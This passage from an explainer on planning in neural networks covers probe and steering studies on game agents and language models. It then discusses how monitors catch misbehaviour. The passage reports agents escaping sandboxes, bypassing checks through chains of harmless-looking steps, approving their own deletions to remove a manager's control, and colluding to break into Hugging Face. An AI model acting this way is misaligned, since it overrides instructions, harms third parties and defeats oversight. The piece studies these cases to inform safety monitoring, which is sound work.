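Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store its plan as information about individual squares. They trained one probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off a given square and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. They took the correct answers from the rest of the game. Each probe received only one layer's 32 numbers for that square, so it had little ability to work out a route by itself.

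Most squares will never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about 90% of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score. For each direction, this combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of the true squares it identifies. A perfect probe scores 1. For upward pushes, 91% of the second-layer probe's labels were correct and it identified 92% of the true squares, giving an F1 of 0.91. The other three directions scored 0.92 or 0.93. Probes for the agent's own steps were less accurate, scoring 0.80 to 0.84 in the last layer.

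Control probes that used the contents of the square, instead of the activations, scored zero for three of the four directions. This control is easy to beat, because the contents of a single square are a poor predictor of where a box will go. With a patch of nine squares, the control scored about 0.4 for box pushes, and the probe on the second layer's activations scored 0.93 or more.

The same method gave evidence against another hypothesis, that the agent stores a list of the moves it will make at each of the next ten steps. Probes for such a list did only slightly better than the control, even though they read a whole layer at once. The agent seems to store its plan as directions tied to locations on the map rather than as an ordered list of moves, although these simple probes would miss a list stored in a more complicated form.

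### How the plan forms

To see how the agent forms a plan, Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows at successive ticks. In one level, the first arrows showed a box going down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, they showed a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which works from both ends until the two halves meet. The researchers built these levels to make such patterns easy to see, so the drawings are suggestive but don't show how often the agent revises a bad plan.

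In a more systematic test, the researchers held the agent still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 games, which let it run for another 15 ticks without any new information. The decoded plan then predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. Standing still would not help the memoriser or the wall-follower in our maze.

Extra time also helped in levels designed to penalise a hasty first move. Each level has a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing the box onto that target blocks the way to another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was shortest and three when it was longest. Search would explain this pattern, but some delay would occur however the network used information about the far box, because it passes information mostly between neighbouring squares.

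Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network with the same design and could predict its box pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Giving the network six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but with more than 16 the rate fell slightly. In levels that it solved only with extra thinking steps, its usual mistake without them was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

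The agent also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Most of these circles came within the first five steps of a level, and holding the agent still for six steps removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So the circles mostly served to give the agent time to compute. A score based on shortest routes, like the one in the GPT-OSS-20B study, would count them as mistakes.

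### Changing the plan

Even the wall-follower, which has no plan, could pass a probe test. Its position and heading determine its next ten moves, so a probe that read its position and heading could learn to predict those moves. If researchers alter the supposed plan and the behaviour changes to match, that is much better evidence that the network uses the plan.

Bush and colleagues made such changes with the directions their probes had learned. For each answer, such as "up" or "never", a probe has a list of 32 weights $w$. To write that answer onto a square, they added the weights to the activations $g$ there:

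$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w$$

Researchers built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and another 200 where it could push the last box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then wrote "never" into the network's representation of the squares on the short route, and an arrow into its representation of the first square on the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the changes with random weights of similar size.

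| Layer changed | Agent takes long path | Same, random weights | Box takes long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In most of these tests, the random changes used as a control sent the agent the long way in about 30% of cases, though the rate varied a lot from one set of random weights to another. This makes the 56.2% result less impressive than it would look on its own. The arrows decoded after a successful intervention also showed the long route, so the agent seems to have formed a different plan and followed it.

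These tests made the agent play worse, but another one made it play better. The researchers took 200 levels with a blockable corridor, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time. They wrote a single arrow on the corridor's entrance, as if the agent were going to walk in there later. With the arrow in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way first and then solved the level. Changing a later step of the plan changed an earlier action, as we would expect if the agent chooses its moves for the sake of later ones. In that layer, writing the better direction on the box itself worked no better than using random weights, though it did work in the third layer.

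### Accurate probes with little causal effect

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used difficult levels to compare probes' accuracy with their causal effect. They changed the activations just enough to make a probe give a different answer, then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 49.3% |
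| Direction of the agent's steps | 0.72 | 7.1% |
| Which box it will move next | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 0.54 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's steps, but changing the next-box answer had almost no effect. Anyone who looked only at the F1 scores would have thought that the agent relied on information about the next box.

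Differences in method may explain why the success rate for the agent's steps was 7.1% here but above 90% in the first experiments. Bush and colleagues used simple levels with two clear routes and altered a whole route at every step, while Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues altered one square and left contradictory information on the others. The box probe's effect rose to 82.5% when the latter team counted it as a success if the agent accepted any of the three alternative directions without obviously trapping the box. A weak effect can therefore mean that the network doesn't use the information, or that the researchers changed too little of it.

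Changing a network's activations can strongly affect its actions without showing that it plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found activations that hold only the agent's next move. Changing these altered its action in 99.7% of cases, the highest rate of anything they tested, but a network without any plan would also need to store its next move. To show planning, researchers must find information about distant moves and show that changing it affects what the agent does now.

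### How the network extends a path

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. They inspected all 96 of its *channels*, where a channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square. They could read planned movement from 59 of these without a probe. For example, one channel might have high values wherever a box is due to move right. When they erased what these path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

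The network builds a path in these channels roughly as follows:

1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. Fixed patterns of weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker patterns let a path turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values. These spread back along a path that leads nowhere and erase it, so that another path can replace it.
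4. Where two paths would push the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The copying in step 2 amounts to a partial world model, because the weights encode where a box will be after a push. To test their account, the researchers multiplied the copying weights by 1.4. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, could then hold a path long enough to solve a 40-by-40 level. They also found the main mechanisms in four more networks they had trained separately.

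The researchers conclude that their network is a learned optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, with an internal search process and objective. The 2024 study, which shares several authors, instead reported with low confidence that the network does not produce several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because its researchers could find no value attached to each plan. The later work found that the strength of a path's activations partly serves as such a value, but it doesn't take the path's length into account. A short path usually wins because it connects a box to a target sooner. The network does generate possible paths, predict where they lead, reject bad ones and act on the winning path, which fits consequentialist planning. Whether it has an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' stricter sense depends on whether path strength counts as one.

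### Looking ahead in chess

An earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), found signs of look-ahead in a much larger network. The network comes from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines it with a hand-written search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network alone, which proposes a move after a single pass through its layers. The version they used has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters and takes only the current position as input, according to a follow-up study, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

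Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solved but that are hard to judge without considering later moves. They changed each board slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and copied Leela's activations on the changed board into its run on the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on Leela's choice of first move, as did cutting a single connection that passes information from that square to the one where the first move lands. A probe could also predict the second move from the activations. The researchers concluded that Leela looks ahead "in certain states", which is a narrower claim than saying it compares several plans.

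Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated these tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They applied Leela's output stage to the activations of earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not, compared with 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved under the same selection rules. The signs of look-ahead were much the same in the failures as in the solved puzzles, though the causal effects were somewhat smaller.

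In the puzzles Leela failed, the later layers had replaced the right move with a safer one. The right move was a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. In 97.0%, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning rated the position after the right move higher than the position after Leela's move. When the researchers steered Leela away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. This supports their explanation, although a push towards aggression would help in these positions even if it harmed Leela's play elsewhere.

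A network can therefore look ahead, find the winning line and then play a different move. Anyone who predicted its move from the look-ahead alone would be wrong, and judging the network only by its final moves would lead them to underestimate its ability to look ahead.

### From games to other systems

These experiments provide little evidence about long-range goals. A Sokoban plan can cover 50 moves or more, but both the plan and the rewards used to train the agent end with the level. The researchers also didn't have to discover a hidden goal, because the targets are visible on the board and they knew in advance what the agent had to achieve.

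There is also no detector that others could apply to a new system. Bush and colleagues had to guess which information a Sokoban planner would store, and their small probes worked because the network keeps that information about each board square at the matching position in its internal state. They believe the same approach would work for other agents, but each one would require a new guess. For a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, they suggest looking for the bricks the agent plans to remove over its next ten hits.

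Even within Sokoban, the best layer to examine depends on the network and on whether the aim is to read the plan or change it. In a nine-layer version of the DRC, probes could read box plans in the sixth to eighth layers, but changing the plan worked much better in the sixth than in the eighth, where the probes were slightly more accurate. Bush and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of planning in a network of a more common design that carries nothing over from one move to the next. Interventions on that network worked very well in the first layer, although probes were more accurate in later layers. Their results from a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, are also preliminary.

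A language model has no game board that researchers can compare with its activations, and its plans could be about anything it can write. Researchers have therefore started with the narrower question of whether it chooses some words before it reaches the point in the text where they appear.

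## Do language models plan ahead without writing the plan down?

Researchers can use rhyming poetry to test whether a language model chooses words before it writes them. The model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or a piece of a word. The second line of a couplet has to make sense and end on a rhyme, so a human poet often thinks of the rhyming word first and writes a line that leads up to it. A model could do something similar, or it could write any sensible line and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word.

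### The rabbit couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a *transcoder*, a second network that approximately reproduces part of the model's calculations using features that people can label. Theirs had 30 million features. Some of the features that contributed to "rabbit" were active on the newline token at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".

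The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at a single token position each time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the newline.

Researchers distinguish *forward planning* from *backward planning*. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, and the representation causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the planned one. This is more than storing a rhyme until the model needs it. Here the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison from the line.

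Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. That figure measures only forward planning, because a line can end in the injected word without leading up to it. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the mention of a meadow makes the colour fit. After a first line about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing earlier in the line leads up to the colour.

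The researchers found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Their tracing method also gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The couplet therefore shows that a language model can plan this way, but not how often it does.

### A test for individual words

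Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned the idea into a test that isn't tied to poetry. It takes a feature that is active at an early position and a token that the model writes later. To count as planning, the feature must pass both parts:

1. *Future-token encoding*: the feature pushes the model's output towards the later token. The researchers list the tokens that the feature promotes most and check whether the later token is among them.
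2. *Precursor influence*: suppressing the feature at the early position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token no longer appears.

If a feature encodes the later token but affects the text only immediately before that token, the case counts as improvisation. A case remains undecided if the later token was already in the prompt, or if suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

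In one test, Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, had to write a function that sorts a list of pairs, such as ("English", 88), by the second item in each pair. It wrote a sort command, then a comma, then an instruction to sort by item 1, which is the second item because the programming language counts from 0. Before the model wrote the comma, a feature on the word "sorted" already pushed towards the later "1". With this feature suppressed, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, ended the function without writing "1", and failed the test. The comma makes sense only if an instruction follows it, so this is backward planning on a small scale.

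The test can probably give false positives, though. In another problem, the model had to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. It used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the earliest feature that counted as planning for the "2" was on the word "find" in the instructions. A language model reads from left to right, and "find" seems to come before the name of the number. If so, the activations at that word couldn't yet contain a plan for this formula, and suppressing the feature must have disturbed the answer in some other way.

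Gemma-2-2B also completed the carrot couplet, with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed both parts of the test. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last token, where information about sounds and compulsion (the "had to" in the first line) came together. Of 60 coding problems that the model solved, the researchers classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither. The model switched between planning and improvising within one problem.

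These results come from a version of Gemma-2-2B trained further to follow instructions. The base version solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. It still showed signs of planning, sometimes towards the wrong token. In the tetrahedral problem, its features pushed towards both the "2" of the right formula and a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula until the researchers suppressed the minus sign. So some planning exists before instruction training, which may mainly improve the choice between plans. The pass rates are weaker evidence for this than the features are, because the planning problems may have been harder.

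### "A" or "an"?

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked whether larger models plan more. They studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a case as latent planning only if a single internal representation both caused the later word and shaped the text before it.

In the simplest task, a model continues sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and a model needs some information about "accountant" to write "an" rather than the more common "a". All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did the same for "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the models in between got smoothly better at using "an" as size increased.

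The smaller models could work out the later word but didn't use it to choose the word before. In a similar task, five dogs are present and four leave, so the sentence has to continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct article less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models write by default. Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which seem to have the mechanism already but activated far fewer of the features when they failed than when they succeeded.

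Most of the "accountant" feature's influence seems to go through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". The researchers tested whether the feature instead pushes directly towards "an" because the two words often occur together. When they froze all the other features, so that only this direct push remained, the effects became much weaker.

Writing a couplet requires more foresight than choosing an article, and the evidence of planning was weaker for couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time and usually started the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features for the end of a line of poetry became active, and the model retrieved the sound to match from the end of the first line. When the researchers changed the sound features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases,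 which is evidence of forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took two lines written by a model, one with steering towards a new rhyme and one without. They removed the last word from each and had the model fill it in while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both lines. Steering had changed the words before the rhyme, but the new words didn't make the rhyme any more likely than the original words did.

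### Why the couplet studies disagree

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and called latent planning a universal mechanism.

They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at a single token while the model wrote. This method needs no transcoder. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma-2-9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" without steering, but with steering its second line ended in "sun and rain".

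To test backward planning, they deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. This left only "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that the line came from a poem. If the model still chose a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have made that rhyme more likely. All 23 models did so, and lines written under steering predicted the new rhyme about as well as ordinary lines predicted theirs.

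Much of the disagreement with Hanna and Ameisen comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, and a strong push at that point could hide a small contribution from the words before it. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so even a small contribution would show up. They also counted preparation that begins only two words from the end, as in "sun and rain". Hanna and Ameisen found some of this late preparation too, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". The two studies are consistent if models mostly prepare a rhyme over the last few words. The test by Nainani and colleagues is stricter in another way, because it looks for a specific later word, so a model that had settled only on a rhyming sound could fail it.

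#### Where the rhyme is stored

When Maar and colleagues steered activations at the last word of the first line, the rhyme changed in all 23 models. But this could happen without planning, because changing the activations there is much like changing the word itself. A model that used the first line only when it reached the rhyming word would also switch to the new rhyme. The newline is a better place to look for a plan because it has no sound of its own. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

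Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this difference in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their probes predicted the coming rhyme from activations at the newline, and did so better in larger models. In Gemma-3, the newline probe's advantage over a probe on the first word of the new line rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

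They then replaced the activations at the newline with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of lines. Because the test used only five pairs of couplets, the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 78%. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Their activations at the newline also contained the rhyme, but the models took it from the last word of the first line when they had to produce it. A monitor that relied only on probes would have reported a plan at the newline in all three large models, although only Gemma-3-27B used it.

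Small models have shown even less sign of a plan at the newline. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin found features by the words they promote, so this search could miss a plan stored in another form. A further experiment avoided that problem by replacing all the activations at the newline with those from a nearly identical poem. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took that poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin treats this as a limit on how far the Haiku result extends, not a refutation of it.

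One report covers a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a tool that translates activations into readable text, and Anthropic reports that the translations show the model planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". A translation is closer to a probe than to a steering experiment, so by itself it doesn't show that the model used the plan. The carrot couplet had also been public since March 2025, so the newer model might have learned it.

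The couplet studies support a link between size and latent planning, but not a simple one. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B and doesn't use the newline. Larger models also rhyme better, and Maar and colleagues found that all their measures of rhyme planning rose and fell with rhyming ability. The example of the dogs that left is more informative, because the smaller models could work out the later word and still didn't prepare for it.

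### How many steps can a model plan at once?

Nobody knows how much planning a model needs to write a couplet. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used a puzzle that fixes the number of planning steps. A *star graph* has a central point with several branches of equal length. Suppose the branches are A–B–C, D–E–F and G–H–I. The model sees all the connections in shuffled order, along with the goal, F. It must name the first point on the path from the centre to F, which is D. A, D and G look alike from the centre, so the model has to work back from F to E to D. Longer branches require more steps.

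The model had to answer immediately, without writing anything first. Xu and colleagues rescaled its accuracy into a skill score, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect. They then tried graphs with different numbers of branches $k$ and credited the model with planning at depth $m$ if

$$\max_{k\in\{2,3,4,5,10\}}\left[\mathrm{Skill}(k,m)-\tau(k)\right]\ge 0$$

The threshold $\tau(k)$ is the lowest score that rules out guessing at a significance level of 0.00001. A model therefore gets credit for a depth if it does detectably better than chance with any number of branches, even if most of its answers are wrong.

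Each model was trained on problems of a single depth, with feedback only on its final answer. The training never included easier problems that might have taught the model part of the method.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on the puzzle | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on the puzzle | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on the puzzle | 5 |
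| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | A few examples in the prompt | 7 |

All these language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network. Going from a tiny transformer to GPT-4o added only two planning steps. Size helped much more with the number of branches, since Qwen2.5-7B could handle ten branches at depth three and the small transformer couldn't. OpenAI doesn't let the public fine-tune GPT-5.4 (March 2026), so seven steps is a lower bound on what it could learn.

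Models trained on five-step problems could also solve six-, seven- and eight-step problems more often than chance, but models trained directly on those longer problems never did better than guessing. So the models could carry out longer searches than they could discover during training. When feedback covers only the final answer, a model learns nothing from getting most of the steps right. A model taught to write out the steps solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates.

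Training on a mix of short and long problems also gets models past the limit. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) used such a curriculum, which Xu and colleagues credit with near-perfect results over at least 15 steps, even in small models. A model can first learn to go back one step and then repeat the operation. In the 2024 study, the models still failed on larger graphs, and making them larger didn't make the search easier to learn once the researchers accounted for the extra computation.

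Other changes in training work too. In *path-star graphs*, which have the same layout, ordinary next-token training tends to teach shortcuts instead of look-ahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state, and these models solved every graph size tested. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models differently and reached up to 31 steps on the star-graph task, so such models can exceed the ceiling of five.

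Theory suggests that the same design could search deeper. A transformer that traced one connection per layer would soon run out of layers, but it could reach further by combining results. If one layer finds the point two steps back from each point, the next layer can combine two of those jumps to go back four. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that each extra layer can double the distance a transformer checks before each move, so five doublings would extend a one-step search to 32 steps. The paper also proves that training can find a two-layer search method, although only for a specially structured set of graphs and with the first layer fixed in advance.

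The results therefore show what models tend to learn under particular kinds of training. Large models are ordinarily trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems that nobody has arranged as a curriculum, and we can't tell from these experiments how much latent search they learn that way.

### Plans for words and plans for the world

Claude 3.5 Haiku was planning only its own next line of verse. It controlled every word of that line, and nothing outside the model could respond and upset the plan. The goal came from the prompt and lasted about half a dozen words. A model that tried to keep itself running would have to predict what people and other software will do, and keep its goal while they act. None of the experiments on couplets or graphs tested this.

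These results do show that a network can use a representation of a later result to choose what it does now, even if its developers trained it mainly to predict text. This is one component of planning towards outcomes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining may not have developed this ability further. During pretraining, the model always continues from the correct earlier text. If it wrongly prefers "a" to "an", the next prediction still follows the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put more pressure on it to plan. They didn't test this hypothesis.

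The mechanisms found so far also differ from task to task. In Gemma-2-9B, the components that carried information about the rhyme through the second line contributed little when the model answered questions. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets in Qwen-3, and think that models learn to plan for common tasks one at a time. If they are right, a detector built for rhymes wouldn't find a plan to acquire computing power, and disabling the rhyme mechanism wouldn't prevent such a plan. As with the game-playing networks, researchers also have to know what to look for. Nainani and colleagues search for a token that the model later writes, but a plan to avoid being switched off might never produce a single word that identifies it.

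Depth in a star graph is the number of reasoning steps that depend on one another. It differs from the planning horizon, which is how far away the result is. A model that keeps a password because it might be useful next month has a long horizon but needs only one or two steps of reasoning.

A system with a low ceiling on latent depth can still make long plans, because it can write down part of a plan, read it back and continue from there, as the twenty-step result suggests. Xu and colleagues regard their ceiling as support for monitoring what models write, since a model that can't work out a complicated plan internally would have to put it into words. But other training methods have produced deeper latent searches. This weakens the support for monitoring, because a developer would first have to establish how much latent search its own training had taught the model.

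## Can monitors find plans in a model's written reasoning and actions?

A *monitor* is a system, usually a second language model, that checks what an AI agent writes and does and flags signs of misbehaviour. It can read a plan in the agent's chain of thought without anyone having to work out how the agent's network stores it. But if the agent leaves out some or all of the plan, the monitor has to infer what is missing from the agent's actions.

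### Why a model may have to write out a long plan

The star-graph experiments suggested that a model may have to write out a plan with too many steps to work out internally. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises earlier work that argues more generally that when a task is difficult enough, the model has to reveal its reasoning because the chain of thought becomes a necessary part of the computation.

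This applies to plans that are hard to work out, which aren't always the dangerous ones. If a plan is simple but has a distant aim, like keeping a password for later use, a monitor would see it only if the model happened to mention it.

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that when AI systems reason in human language, developers can look for the intent to misbehave before it turns into action. They accept that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that the opportunity to monitor reasoning is fragile, because developers could lose it by changing what reinforcement learning rewards or by adopting designs that reason in activations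 instead of words. They ask developers to consider the effect on monitoring before making such changes.

*Monitorability* is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. It differs from *faithfulness*, which is whether the written reasoning gives the real reasons for an answer. In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions and checked whether they mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models showed poor faithfulness, but a monitor doesn't need a complete account of a model's reasons. If the written reasoning includes steps towards a harmful action, that may be enough to detect the plan, even if the model doesn't explain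 why it chose it.

### How a monitor works

In the simplest arrangement, the monitor receives the agent's instructions, a record of its work, and a question such as "Is the agent trying to get around a restriction?" It returns a score. If the score is above a cutoff, the system might save the record for later, pause the agent, or alert a person.

The cutoff is hard to choose because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of a million sessions contain a violation, and a monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. It will produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If a second monitor has the same error rates, makes unrelated mistakes and checks only the flagged sessions, about 81 real cases and 100 false ones remain, which people could review.

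OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers of this kind, and Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* gives the details:

1. Probes look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. OpenAI has tuned them to miss little, at the cost of false alarms. It is still testing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag also goes to the next layer.
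2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment.
4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is evidence that monitoring can be fast enough to be useful, but we can't infer from one detected escape how many others the monitors missed.

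### Single actions and whole sequences

A monitor can also work without any written reasoning. Let's return to the company that is moving its records to a new database, and suppose that a manager must approve the deletion of the originals. The agent doing the work takes four steps:

1. It creates a group called "migration reviewers".
2. It adds the manager's account and its own to the group.
3. It changes the approval rule so that any member of the group can approve a deletion.
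4. It requests the deletion and approves its own request.

Each step could be ordinary administration, and a monitor that scores one action at a time might pass them all. Together, the steps remove the manager's control over the deletion. A monitor of the reasoning might have caught this at the first step, if the agent had written that it didn't want to wait for the manager. A monitor of the action sequence detects the pattern later, but it can do so even if the agent wrote nothing. It also needs access to the agent's instructions, because the manager might have asked for this arrangement before going on holiday.

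OpenAI encountered this problem in practice with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a test from when staff began using the model internally. They told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results to the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in the *sandbox* (the isolated environment meant to contain it), and posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

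In another case, the model got past a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole *trajectory*, everything the model has done so far. When the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

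The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved before. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and started exploring other machines, including some belonging to other employees, without a good reason. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

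This account gives good reasons to monitor sequences, but it doesn't show how well the monitor works. OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rates, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays. Several safeguards also changed at once, so we can't tell how much of the later good behaviour was due to the monitor.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

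In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 agent transcripts, including their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

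The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. Its developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. But some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store this way, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

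#### What the records showed

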